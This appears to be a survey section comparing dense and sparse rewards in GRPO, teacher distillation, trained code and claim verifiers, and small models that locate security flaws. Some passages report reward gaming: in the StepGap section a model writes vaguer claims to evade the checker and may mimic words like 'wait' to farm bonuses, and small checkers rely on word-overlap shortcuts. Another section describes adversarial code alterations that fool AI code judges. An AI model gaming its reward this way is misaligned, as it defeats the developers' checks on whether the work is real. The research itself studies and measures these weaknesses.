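Without a worked solution, a finer signal usually takes extra computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (November 2026), Singh, Chen and colleagues tested whether the signal improves training enough to justify that computation. They preregistered each study by writing down the hypotheses and main comparisons before running it, though in their own files instead of a public registry. They compared methods at equal budgets, measured both in tokens generated during training and in GPU hours. They completed 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using math problems with numeric answers.

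The main dense reward estimates how much each part of a solution helps, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit. The researchers cut a solution at five points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's reward is the change in that estimate from its start to its end. If three of the four endings from the start of a segment are correct but only one of the four from its end is, the segment's reward is −0.5 and it probably contains a mistake.

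The endings served only to compute the reward, but they took up 91% of all generated tokens. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 584 updates with the sparse reward and only 50 with the dense one.

After the same number of updates, the dense reward led by 1.5 percentage points. It trailed by 14.3 points at equal tokens and by 7.8 points at equal training time. The deficit is smaller at equal training time because a graphics processor can generate many endings at once. Using one ending per cut instead of four reduced the deficits to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

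Singh and colleagues also trained models with four versions of the dense reward, each for as long as the sparse-reward run took to use up its token budget. None beat the sparse reward, and the closest two trailed it by 1.1 points.

An alternative that uses less compute replaced the endings with a simple statistical model that predicts success from the language model's internal activity. The better of its two versions led by 0.7 points at equal tokens but trailed by 0.7 at equal training time, because fitting the predictor also takes time.

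Developers sometimes try to predict such results without a full training run by using a gradient test, which compares the update a reward would produce with an independent estimate of the update that would most improve accuracy. By this test, the four-ending reward was 1.56 times as efficient as the sparse reward per update but only 0.15 times as efficient per token. The test ranked the versions with one, two and four endings correctly, but it overestimated the accuracy they would reach. It also predicted average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points over the course of training for the two forms of the statistical predictor, while the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. A test with errors this large can rule out a reward that takes far too much compute, but it can't confirm a gain of a point or two.

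### Choosing problems instead of refining the reward

Singh and colleagues had more success addressing uniform groups by keeping the sparse reward and changing the problems. For each update, their system predicts the success rate on 24 candidate problems and trains mostly on those with predicted rates closest to 50%. With the same number of tokens, this selection raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

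They predicted that selection would help only when the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidates. Five of six preregistered tests were consistent with this prediction. In the sixth, on Llama-3.2-1B, the predicted gain did not appear.

Selection increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them, so reducing the number of uniform groups is not enough by itself to raise accuracy. The result seems to depend on whether selection shifts training towards easier or harder problems. Choosing problems that the model solves about half the time shifts training towards easier problems if the model fails most of them, and towards harder ones if it solves most of them.

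Even this gain came mostly from faster learning early in training. When the sparse method started with twice the learning rate, it came within half a point of the same accuracy without selecting problems.

These results cover small models, short training runs and simplified versions of published methods. In its original form, VinePPO reached the best accuracy of an older reinforcement learning method in as little as a third of the time. The comparison of added compute with benefit is the part most likely to apply to verifiers. Finishing a verifier's rationale 20 times would also multiply the text generated in training, and an unhelpful rationale would still lead to the right verdict about half the time. A developer could first try options that need less compute, such as choosing claims near the limit of the verifier's ability or adjusting the learning rate.

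### A teacher's signal on each token

A large teacher can also supply a dense reward, by rating every token the student writes. In May 2026, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, proposed a rule for combining this signal with a sparse reward when labelled problems are scarce. Their sparse-to-dense principle is to spend the labels on the teacher, which is better able to discover good solutions, and then pass the skill to the student through token-level supervision. The procedure has four stages:

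1. The teacher trains with GRPO on the labelled problems, with a right-or-wrong reward.
2. The teacher writes solutions, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in them.
3. The student writes its own solutions, and the teacher's probabilities provide a reward for each token. This is on-policy distillation.
4. If any labelled problems remain unused, the student trains on them with GRPO.

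In stage 3, the reward for token t is

r_t = β · log(P_teacher / P_student),

where the two probabilities are those that each model gives to the token after the same preceding text, and β sets the scale. With β = 1, a token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.2 earns log 3, or about 1.1. If the teacher gives it only 0.02, it earns about −2.3. Every token can get a signal, even when all the solutions in a group are wrong. But the reward measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, not whether the answer is right.

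Stage 2 makes this signal more stable. A student that has not yet learned from the teacher often generates tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and a few extreme penalties can then dominate the update.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, a harder competition. No row includes stage 4.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
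|---|---|---|
| Direct GRPO on the student | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Direct GRPO, about four times the compute | 76.1 | 20.1 |
| 8B teacher without stage 1 | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| 8B teacher, SFT instead of GRPO in stage 1 | 76.9 | 22.1 |
| 8B teacher, stages 1 to 3 | 79.3 | 25.2 |
| 8B teacher without stage 2 | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| 8B teacher without stage 3 | 76.0 | 22.4 |
| 1.7B teacher, stages 1 to 3 | 76.5 | 20.6 |

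The full procedure beat direct GRPO by 3.4 points on MATH-500. When the teacher skipped stage 1, the same token-level supervision left the student 4.4 points below direct GRPO, so a dense signal can be worse than a sparse one if the teacher has not learned the task well. Sang and colleagues found the same ranking with a Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, and again in code generation.

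In the last row, the teacher is no larger than the student, which separates the effect of dense rewards from that of the teacher's size. This teacher improved on direct GRPO by only 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the gain therefore came from what the larger model had learned, which token-level supervision passed on effectively. A 14-billion-parameter teacher did no better than the 8-billion one.

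The procedure with the 8-billion-parameter teacher took about four times the compute of direct GRPO. A developer training more students from the same teacher would not need to repeat most of that computation. Using the same total compute for direct GRPO raised the student's score by only 0.2 points, so longer training was not a substitute. The margins of error, about a point on MATH-500, account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

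Sparse rewards became useful to the student once it had learned from the teacher. In another experiment, stages 1 to 3 used half of the labelled problems, and the student scored 75.4% on MATH-500. GRPO on the unused half raised its score to 78.5%, while the same amount of GRPO on the half it had already used raised it only to 75.7%.

This suggests training a large verifier on the labelled verdicts before distilling it. ThinknCheck's teacher had no such training, and Rao and colleagues used the labels only to discard the teacher's wrong verdicts. Wu and Raghunathan made their teacher more reliable by showing it the correct solution. None of these studies compared the three approaches on the same checking task. Token-level supervision requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in this form, a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student. These requirements rule out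 many commercial models. A later section describes on-policy distillation for detecting prompt injection.

Even a well-trained teacher can mislead on individual problems. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* that a teacher may give high probability to a plausible wrong solution, or low probability to a correct one that takes an unfamiliar route. They use an automatic answer check to decide when to trust the teacher's signal. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) instead has the teacher attempt each problem and uses the results to choose between distillation and GRPO. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the strength of the teacher's signal according to how well it agrees with the answer check. All three methods need known answers, even when the teacher supplies most of the signal.

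### A checker as the source of the reward

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, used a verifier to produce the dense reward. In work from May 2026, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching, and a checker examined each step. The checker combines GPT-4.1-mini with a small model that judges whether one text follows from another. It gives a step one of four labels, each with its own reward:

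| Checker's verdict on the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| No gap in the evidence | +0.20 |
| Missing bridge: relevant evidence that does not establish the claim | −0.05 |
| Irrelevant evidence | −0.10 |
| Contradicted claim | +0.05 |

The model receives a small bonus for a contradicted claim because a penalty had worked badly. With the penalty, contradictions declined steadily, partly because the model wrote vaguer claims that the checker could not easily reject, and the share of answer claims supported by the evidence fell. With the small bonus, contradictions rose and then declined, while the share of supported claims increased. A bonus of 0.02 led to the same vagueness as the penalty, and contradictions did not decline with a bonus of 0.10. These tests lasted only 200 training iterations, and the comparison of bonus sizes used a single seed.

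Further rewards encourage the model to act on the verdict. It earns 0.10 for a new search after a missing bridge or irrelevant evidence and 0.15 for withdrawing a contradicted claim, and it loses 0.15 for ignoring the problem. This creates another possible loophole, because a contradicted claim followed by a supported correction earns 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.40, the same as two supported claims. The program detects withdrawals partly by words such as "actually" and "wait", which the model could easily imitate. Ji and colleagues saw no such behaviour in their 200-iteration runs but warn that longer training could produce it.

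Over three seeds, exact-match accuracy rose from 32.1% with the sparse reward to 35.4% with the full reward. The paper's larger figure of 5.6 points comes from a comparison of single runs. A reward with only two labels, gap or no gap, gave 31.0%, slightly below the sparse reward. Scoring every step therefore helped the model only when the reward distinguished between kinds of error.

The gain did not transfer to Llama-3.1-8B, where the full reward lowered accuracy from 28.1% to 25.4% and the two-label version lowered it to 19.2%. Ji and colleagues had tuned the reward sizes on Qwen and suspect that these sizes did not suit Llama.

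The checker is unreliable. On 181 steps labelled by people, its balanced accuracy was 60.6%, and its F1 of 72.0% was no better than flagging every step would achieve. It can still help in training because errors that do not favour any particular behaviour partly cancel out over many steps. Vague claims are a bigger problem because the checker consistently fails to flag them, so training reinforces them.

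Cost was a smaller problem here than with repeated endings. A full run made about 72,000 calls to GPT-4.1-mini, which cost $22. Ji and colleagues also distilled the checker into a 7-billion-parameter model, using SFT on 1,000 labelled steps. The student kept 87% of the teacher's F1, but training with its rewards produced a gain of only 1.7 points, about half the gain from the teacher's rewards.

For nearly half of the gaps it missed, the student found a quotation that seemed relevant and approved the step without checking whether the quotation supported the claim. ThinknCheck's reliance on shared words was a similar shortcut. A small verifier may therefore score almost as well as its teacher on a test set and still be much less useful for training another model.

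### When a denser reward helps

The table sets the gains against the costs. Each result is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from training on a right-or-wrong reward.

| Source of the finer signal | Extra cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the answer, 0.8B | Almost none | +3.4 at equal updates |
| Matching a worked solution, 0.5B | Worked solutions | +10.0 at equal updates |
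| Four endings from each cut, 1.5B | 91% of generated tokens | −14.3 at equal tokens, −7.8 at equal time |
| GRPO-trained 8B teacher, 1.7B | About four times the compute | +3.2 at equal compute |
| Checker with four labels, 7B | $22 in calls per run | +3.3 on Qwen, −2.7 on Llama |

Dense rewards can help most when successes are rare and most groups therefore receive equal scores. The rewards must also track what the developer wants, and they must take little enough compute that the benefit of better updates outweighs the loss from having fewer of them. If a model already succeeds on a fair share of its problems, the sparse reward may be enough.

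A verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts seldom lacks correct answers to reward, but some of them are lucky guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that explain which of two responses is better. One 7-billion-parameter judge chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation 44% of the time, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 26% of the time, whereas correct answers in mathematics very rarely came with invalid reasoning. A sparse reward for verdicts therefore reinforces many flawed explanations, even when the scores within a group differ.

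Wang and colleagues added a bonus when a correct choice came with an explanation that made the same main points as a human one. Judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained this way chose the better response more often than judges trained on the choice alone. The human explanation made scoring more accurate. On 49 explanations the researchers had labelled, GPT-5-mini correctly told good from bad 49% of the time when it judged them directly, and 86% of the time when it compared their main points with the human version.

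## Code checkers at three sizes, tested on altered code

Running a program against good tests usually shows whether it is correct, so programming contests provide many checking problems with known answers. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) uses these problems to train verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each verifier reads a programming problem and two to five programs, then has to pick the only correct program without running any of them.

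Such a verifier would be most useful for code that is hard to run because it has no tests or depends on other software. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used contest problems because these have reliable labels. They released the study in January 2026 and later revised it. Like the experiments in the previous section, it compares training methods under controlled conditions, but its models learn to check code.

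### How execution supplies the labels

Each problem comes with about 25 tests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues dropped problems whose tests often gave the wrong result for programs already known to be right or wrong, which left 4,903. Eight open models then wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and an isolated system ran every program and recorded the share of tests it passed. Each list of programs contains one that passes all its tests, which is the label, and one to four that fail some. No person or larger model has to judge the code, though a program that passes all its tests may still contain a mistake that none of them triggers.

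The four possible list lengths are equally common in the tests, so a verifier that guesses is right (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/4 = 32.1% of the time.

The 50,000 training lists contain programs from the four weaker generators, which have 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and the wrong programs pass at most half of their tests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues evaluated the verifiers on new problems in four ways. The ordinary evaluation uses lists like those in the training data. The second uses programs from stronger generators with 27 to 70 billion parameters, but the wrong ones still pass at most half of their tests. The third uses wrong programs from the weaker generators that are nearly correct, passing 70 to 90% of their tests.

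The fourth, adversarial test alters the programs in the ordinary test's lists without changing what they do. Some alterations make the wrong programs look more trustworthy, while others make the correct one look suspect. Because the programs still behave the same way, a drop in score comes from the alterations and not from a new topic or format. This is rarely true of tests on new attack types.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues chose the alterations by testing twelve on untrained reasoning models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which had to pick between two programs. They measured the share of changed answers that moved to the wrong program. Random switching would give about 50%, and the six alterations they kept averaged 63 to 76%. For all six, the share was lowest in the 7-billion-parameter model, so larger size alone did not protect against them. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025)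 also reports that superficial changes swayed every language model it tested as a judge of code, in five programming languages, and that larger models were not reliably more robust.

### The full recipe

The starting models had already learned to reason at length by imitating a larger teacher, DeepSeek R1, which taught them general reasoning but gave them no verdicts on code. They were then trained as verifiers with GRPO, using 16 outputs of up to 16,384 tokens each for every list of programs. An output earns 1 for naming the correct program and 0 otherwise. The training also encourages the required format and discourages overlong outputs.

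This reward is sparse, but it gives a signal from the start. Even a model that guesses at random among five programs has a 97% chance of picking the correct one at least once in 16 tries, so the answers in a group are rarely all wrong.

Training took 781 updates with 64 lists each, about one pass through the data, and produced roughly 800,000 outputs. At the rental price that Venkatkrishna and colleagues assume, training would cost about $6,100 for the smallest verifier, $11,800 for the middle one and $28,900 for the largest. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each verifier picked the correct program.

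| Verifier | Ordinary code | Stronger generators | Near-correct programs | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 49.6 | 46.1 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| 7B | 74.8 | 67.3 | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| 14B | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 | 83.7 |
| Guessing | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

Stronger generators caused only a small drop. The wrong programs in this test fail at least half of their tests whichever generator wrote them, so stronger generators' mistakes are no subtler here. This explains the apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found that verifiers accept far more wrong answers from strong generators than from weak ones. Near-correct programs do contain subtler mistakes, and they caused the largest drop at every checker size.

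The task is also easier than accepting or rejecting a single program, because the verifier is told that exactly one candidate is right and can compare the programs to rule some out. A developer with five attempts from a generator has no such guarantee, and all five may be wrong.

### How much skill the alterations remove

On altered code, the 7-billion-parameter verifier lost 9.8 points and the 1.5-billion-parameter one lost 8.6, which makes the smaller model look slightly more robust. But the smaller model had much less to lose, since guessing would already give it 32.1%. A fairer measure is the share of its above-chance skill that a verifier loses:

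share lost = (ordinary score − altered score) / (ordinary score − 32.1).

For the smallest verifier, this is 8.6/17.5, or about 49%. For the middle one it is 9.8/42.7, or 23%, and for the largest 4.4/55.9, or 8%. By the same measure, near-correct programs removed about half of the two smaller verifiers' skill and 38% of the largest one's.

Size is only part of the explanation. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained versions limited to 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Based on their scores, these versions lost the following shares of their skill.

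| Reasoning limit in training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 109% | 56% | 37% |
| 8,192 tokens | 59% | 39% | 27% |
| 16,384 tokens | 49% | 23% | 8% |

A share above 100% means the verifier fell below chance. At every size, verifiers trained with a longer reasoning limit kept more of their skill. The 14-billion-parameter verifier with the shortest limit and the 7-billion-parameter verifier with the longest scored about the same on ordinary code, at 73.2% and 74.8%. But altered code misled the smaller verifier less, and it scored 65.0% compared with 58.1% for the larger one.

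Training on altered code helped the smallest verifier less. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained a verifier of this size on a mixture of all four kinds of material, applying the alterations at random so that they gave no clue to the right answer. It scored 34.1% on altered code. A verifier trained only on ordinary code scored 31.2% with the shortest reasoning limit and 41.0% with the longest.

These shares come from one training run per version, and the published margins of error do not cover variation between runs. The alterations were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who could try new ones against a particular verifier might do more damage.

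### Removing one part at a time

Long reasoning, on-policy training and learning from wrong outputs all increase the compute GRPO needs. To see what each contributes, Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared the full recipe with methods that each lack one of the three, training them all for the same number of updates.

The short-reasoning versions started from ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models and had outputs limited to 4,096 tokens. The version without on-policy training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed collection of output pairs, each with one right and one wrong verdict, and makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. The version without wrong outputs used RAFT, which samples fresh outputs as GRPO does but imitates only the correct ones. An intermediate version of GRPO took four updates from each batch of samples before drawing new ones, so its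 data were slightly out of date. SFT on a fixed set of correct outputs lacks both on-policy training and wrong outputs.

The table shows the average score on the four tests.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Short reasoning | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| Fixed pairs (DPO) | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| Slightly outdated samples | 39.0 | 55.5 | 75.3 |
| Correct outputs only (RAFT) | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
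| Fixed correct outputs (SFT) | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |

The benefit of long reasoning grows with model size, from 9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 15 at 7 billion and 26 at 14 billion. Part of this comes from the starting models, because only the full recipe used models already trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. With the same limit of 4,096 tokens, these models scored only 1 to 2 points higher than ordinary chat models at the two smaller sizes and 8 points higher at the largest. The rest came from allowing the verifiers to reason for longer. Doubling the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens added 1.8 points for the smallest verifier and 11.6 for the largest.

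The reasoning style did not always help verifiers handle altered code. The 7-billion-parameter verifier that started from a chat model lost 22% of its above-chance skill on altered code, while the reasoning version with the same limit lost 56%. The reasoning version regained its advantage on altered code only at the longest limit.

On-policy training, by contrast, matters less as the model grows. Replacing it with fixed pairs lowers performance by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.2 at 7 billion and 6.7 at 14 billion. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is the most important part of the recipe for small verifiers.

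On-policy training mostly helped the smallest verifier finish its answers. After training on fixed pairs, the model gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time because it often kept writing without reaching one, and unreadable verdicts count as wrong. Dividing its score by this rate shows that about 49% of its readable verdicts were right, compared with 45% for the full recipe. This doesn't prove that the model trained on fixed pairs judged better, since it may have finished more often on easy lists, but it gives no sign that on-policy training improved the smallest model's judgment. At 14 billion parameters, nearly all verdicts were readable under both methods, and the full recipe chose better, with 84% of its readable verdicts right, compared with 74% for training on fixed pairs.

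The effect of training on wrong outputs also has to be corrected for unreadable verdicts. Leaving wrong outputs out of training lowers the score by 12 to 13 points at every size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the verifier trained only on correct outputs gave a readable verdict 73% of the time, and 44% of those verdicts were right, about the same share as with the full recipe. At the largest size, it gave a readable verdict 97% of the time but still scored far below the full recipe.

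One reason is that RAFT, the imitation method, keeps training on lists the model already solves. When all 16 outputs for a list are correct, RAFT trains on all of them, while GRPO learns nothing from that list. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter model overfitted to easy lists and averaged only 51.2%. Using at most five correct outputs per list raised the average to the 67.2% in the table. Even with this limit, the larger models' rewards stopped rising during training or began to fall.

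Training Olmo3-7B, a model from another family, with the same methods gave broadly similar results. The full recipe averaged 76.1%, and short reasoning did worst, at 57.3%.

### A cheaper recipe and its weak point

Training the 14-billion-parameter verifier on fixed pairs would cost about $5,500 for 781 updates, including creating the pairs, compared with $28,900 for the full recipe. It would also cost less than using the full recipe on a model half the size, and it produces a verifier that scores 9 points higher. Developers who can run a 14-billion-parameter model would get more for their money by training it on fixed pairs than by training a smaller model on-policy.

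The reduced recipe saves resources but produces a less robust verifier. That verifier trails the full-recipe version by 5.5 points on ordinary code and by 12.6 on altered code, where it loses 23% of its above-chance skill, compared with 8% for the full-recipe version. Venkatkrishna and colleagues consider the full recipe worth the extra resources only where developers expect stronger generators or adversarial changes.

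On near-correct programs, the cheaper verifier scored slightly higher than the full recipe, at 67.6% against 66.8%. However, the full recipe gave no readable verdict on almost 10% of these lists, compared with only 1% for the cheaper verifier. Among readable verdicts, the full recipe was right 74% of the time and the cheaper verifier 68%. Some of the unreadable outputs probably hit the length limit, so a higher limit in use might recover part of the loss.

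The verifiers also remained partly effective on material from other sources. Venkatkrishna and colleagues took 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of contest problems, and had a 7-billion-parameter generator write 16 solutions to each. Choosing one solution per problem at random would solve 15.6% of the problems, and choosing perfectly would solve 26.2%. The three verifiers trained with the full recipe reached 19.9%, 22.8% and 24.8%, which is 41%, 68% and 87% of the possible improvement. The 14-billion-parameter verifier trained with less compute reached 23.8%, but the margins of error are about 2.5 points, so the difference between 23.8% and 24.8% is too small to rely on.

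On Themis-CodeRewardBench, which covers a wider range of coding tasks and criteria, the two 14-billion-parameter verifiers both scored about 85%. On the code questions of RM-Bench, which was designed to expose judges that favor style over correctness, the verifier trained with the full recipe scored 80.8% and the one given less training scored 71.1%. As with the altered code, the extra training helped most where appearance could mislead.

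A verifier used to reward a generator during training must rank wrong programs as well as find the right one. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The full recipe's values of 0.19, 0.41 and 0.52 mean that about 60%, 71% and 76% of pairs were in the right order. For near-correct programs, even the largest verifier ordered only about 65% of pairs correctly.

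### Finer rewards did not help

Before the main experiments, Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried four rewards on the 7-billion-parameter verifier. Two were sparse, given only when the verifier named the correct program from either a pair or a list of two to five. For the other two, the verifier scored every program from 0 to 10. With pairs, the reward depended on accuracy, confidence and format. With lists, the verifier received 1 point for giving the correct program the highest score and another point if that score was 10.

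The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly, where guessing would give 50%. RunBugRun is a separate collection of correct and faulty programs.

| Reward | Contest programs | RunBugRun |
|---|---|---|
| Name the correct program in a list | 80.0 | 73.2 |
| Score both programs in a pair | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| Score every program in a list | 77.4 | 71.0 |
| Name the correct program in a pair | 77.2 | 70.8 |

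The sparse reward on lists came first in both tests. The graded reward on pairs came second on contest programs but last on RunBugRun. As with the claim splitter, the finer reward looked better on familiar material than on new material. The differences on contest programs are small, though, and each result comes from a single run.

Lists may work better than pairs because they make guessing less likely to earn the reward. A random guess is right half the time with two programs but only a fifth of the time with five, so a correct choice from a longer list is better evidence of sound reasoning. Longer lists therefore reduce lucky verdicts without a denser reward or a second model to judge the explanations.

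### Why reinforcement learning failed in a claim checker of similar size

GRPO produced the best 1.5-billion-parameter code verifier, but Rao and colleagues found that it made an untrained 1-billion-parameter claim checker less accurate, and that using it after some SFT worked less well than SFT alone. The two studies compared GRPO with different alternatives, so their results conflict less than they seem to. For the code verifier, GRPO beat other ways of training on long reasoning, some of which left the small model unable to finish. For the claim checker, the alternative was SFT on short, filtered rationales from a larger model, which worked well. The small code verifier covered only about a quarter of the distance from chance to a perfect score, while the claim checker trained by SFT covered more than half.

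The training conditions also differed. The table adds a third case, in which Sagtani and Garg trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find the faults in failed AI training jobs (*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

| | Code verifier, 1.5B | Claim checker, 1B | Fault finder, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Had imitated long reasoning | General model, or after some SFT | General model, or after SFT |
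| Reward | Right program, readable verdict | Right verdict, correct format | Partial credit for each part of the answer |
| Longest output | 16,384 tokens | 378 tokens | Short structured answer |
| Updates | 781 | 400 | 60 |
| Outputs sampled | About 800,000 | At most 32,000 | About 7,700 |

The starting model matters because GRPO can only reinforce what the model already produces. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested this by giving models examples of useful reasoning habits before reinforcement learning. The habits mattered more than whether the examples reached correct solutions. The code verifiers had learned such habits from DeepSeek R1. The untrained claim checker did worse when asked to reason than when it answered directly, so it had little good reasoning for GRPO to reinforce.

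Venkatkrishna and colleagues' short-reasoning version comes closest to the claim checker's conditions. It started from an ordinary chat model of 1.5 billion parameters, and after 781 updates it averaged 35.4%, only 3 points above chance. Reinforcement learning achieved little at this size in their experiments too, until the model had both a better starting model and a longer reasoning limit. On ordinary code, the better starting model added 4 points and the longer limit another 7. Even the short-reasoning version could write ten times as much as the claim checker, although checking a claim against a document may need less reasoning than tracing a program.

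The claim checker's second run began after some SFT on rationales, so the starting model can't explain its result. The word-overlap shortcut, which the reward also favored, is a more likely cause. In the code lists, the right and wrong programs address the same problem and come from the same group of generators, which leaves fewer superficial clues to exploit.

Reinforcement learning can work for claim checking in larger models. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter checker by SFT on explanations from a large DeepSeek model, then by GRPO. Its average macro-F1 on twelve datasets was 82.6% after SFT alone and 86.4% after both stages. GRPO without SFT raised the original chat model from 56.3% to 83.4%, so a general chat model was a good enough starting point at this size.

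The reward also gave credit for explanations that led an untrained model to the right verdict, but this accounted for only 0.7 of the 3.8 points that GRPO added. The choice of claims may have mattered more. The second stage used new claims, many of which require linking several facts, and a verifier can't judge those reliably from shared words. A 3-billion-parameter version trained in both stages reached 83.4%, but that figure doesn't separate the effects of GRPO and SFT.

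Training time is the hardest factor to assess. The code verifier learned from at least 25 times as many sampled outputs as the claim checker. In the fault-finding experiment, 60 GRPO updates raised the general model's score only from 0.309 to 0.325 out of 1, though more updates might have helped. SFT on 1,200 correct answers raised it to 0.828, and 60 GRPO updates after SFT brought it to 0.830, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

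They might have helped less after SFT because the model had begun to repeat its mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had not fully solved, three separate attempts received identical scores. Sagtani and Garg suggest that this left GRPO little to learn from despite the partial-credit reward, because outputs that miss the same part of the answer receive the same fraction. They did only one training run of each kind and present the explanation as a hypothesis.

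No experiment has varied these factors one at a time in a claim checker of about 1 billion parameters. For the run that began without SFT, the best-supported explanations are the starting model and how much room it had to reason. For the run that began with SFT, the best-supported explanation is the word-overlap shortcut. SFT on a good teacher's examples is the safer first step for a small model that needs to write only a short rationale, and it took far less computation in both the claim-checking and fault-finding experiments.

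## Small models that look for security flaws in code

A program can pass all its tests and still let an attacker in. The flaw may be a few lines in a repository of thousands of files, whereas the code verifiers in the previous section compared short, complete programs. Two systems from 2026 use small models trained to look for security flaws. Antares searches a whole repository and names the files that contain a vulnerability. The other system, a smart-contract auditor, examines a short piece of code and writes a report.

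### Searching a repository

In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues at Cisco (2026) trained models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, starting from IBM's open Granite 4.0 models. The model receives a general description of one type of weakness, such as unsafe handling of file paths, from the public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue. It can run up to 15 read-only commands to list, search and read files. It then either submits a list of files or reports that it found no vulnerability.

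The test has 500 tasks from 290 real repositories. The score for each task is the F1 of the submitted file list, which combines precision (the share of named files that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable files that are named).

Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 85% of the data was security reasoning and research examples from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The rest showed a model searching repositories through a terminal. An additional objective taught the students to form similar internal representations of command outputs of the same kind, such as file listings. This helped the smallest model most, raising its score after SFT from 2.1% to 10.8%.

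The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 6.9% on the test, while the 3-billion-parameter student scored 19.8% after SFT. The teacher may have passed on knowledge about vulnerabilities, but the students probably learned how to search from the terminal examples and the additional objective.

### A reward with five parts

GRPO then trained the models on complete searches. A program computes the reward, which has five parts.

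| Part | What it encourages | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Naming the files that contain the vulnerability | Finding the flaw |
| Submission | Finishing with an answer and not declaring the code clean too soon | Orderly behaviour |
| Tool use | Issuing valid commands | Orderly behaviour |
| Exploration | Gathering evidence before answering | Orderly behaviour |
| Penalty | Avoiding invalid or invented file names | Orderly behaviour |

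Only the localisation part of the reward depends on where the flaw is. When every attempt in a group names the wrong files, the other four parts can still give the attempts different scores. This leaves fewer groups without a training signal, but when every attempt is wrong, the model learns only to search in an orderly way. Vijay and colleagues report that the submission and tool-use parts steadied early training, and that localisation later became the main difference between good and bad attempts. They do not publish the weights of the five parts. They also did not train with a sparse reward or with any part removed, so their results show what GRPO added after SFT, but not how much of that came from the denser reward.

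| Model and stage | F1, % | Precision, % | Recall, % | Files named per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M, SFT | 10.8 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 1.30 |
| 350M, SFT and GRPO | 13.5 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 4.23 |
| 1B, SFT | 18.8 | 26.3 | 17.9 | 1.55 |
| 1B, SFT and GRPO | 20.9 | 26.2 | 22.4 | 2.95 |
| 3B, SFT | 19.8 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 2.68 |
| 3B, SFT and GRPO | 22.3 | 30.3 | 22.1 | 1.84 |

The smallest model improved by naming more than three times as many files, while the largest became more selective. After GRPO, the two smaller models used 87 to 89% of their commands for text searches and seldom read the files they found. The largest used 52% for searches and 37% for reading. GRPO also reduced the variation between test runs by 42 to 65%.

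### Comparison with larger models

With the same tools and 15 commands, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 22.9% at its highest reasoning setting, barely above the 3-billion-parameter Antares. GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters, scored 18.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.2%. Semgrep, the best of the conventional scanners that search for fixed patterns, scored 8.6%.

Antares was trained in this same setting, so it had an advantage over the general-purpose models. GPT-5 scored 4.8%, half the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini, so some of these models may have had more trouble with the format than with the search. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 28.4% when Vijay and colleagues let it use its own tools with no limit on commands.

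That run cost about $1,658, however. Antares finished all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes for under $1, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. Antares is cheap enough for an organisation to rescan its code after every change, and the organisation can run the models locally. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that Cisco offered the two smaller models to users it had verified as defenders and kept the largest for its own products.

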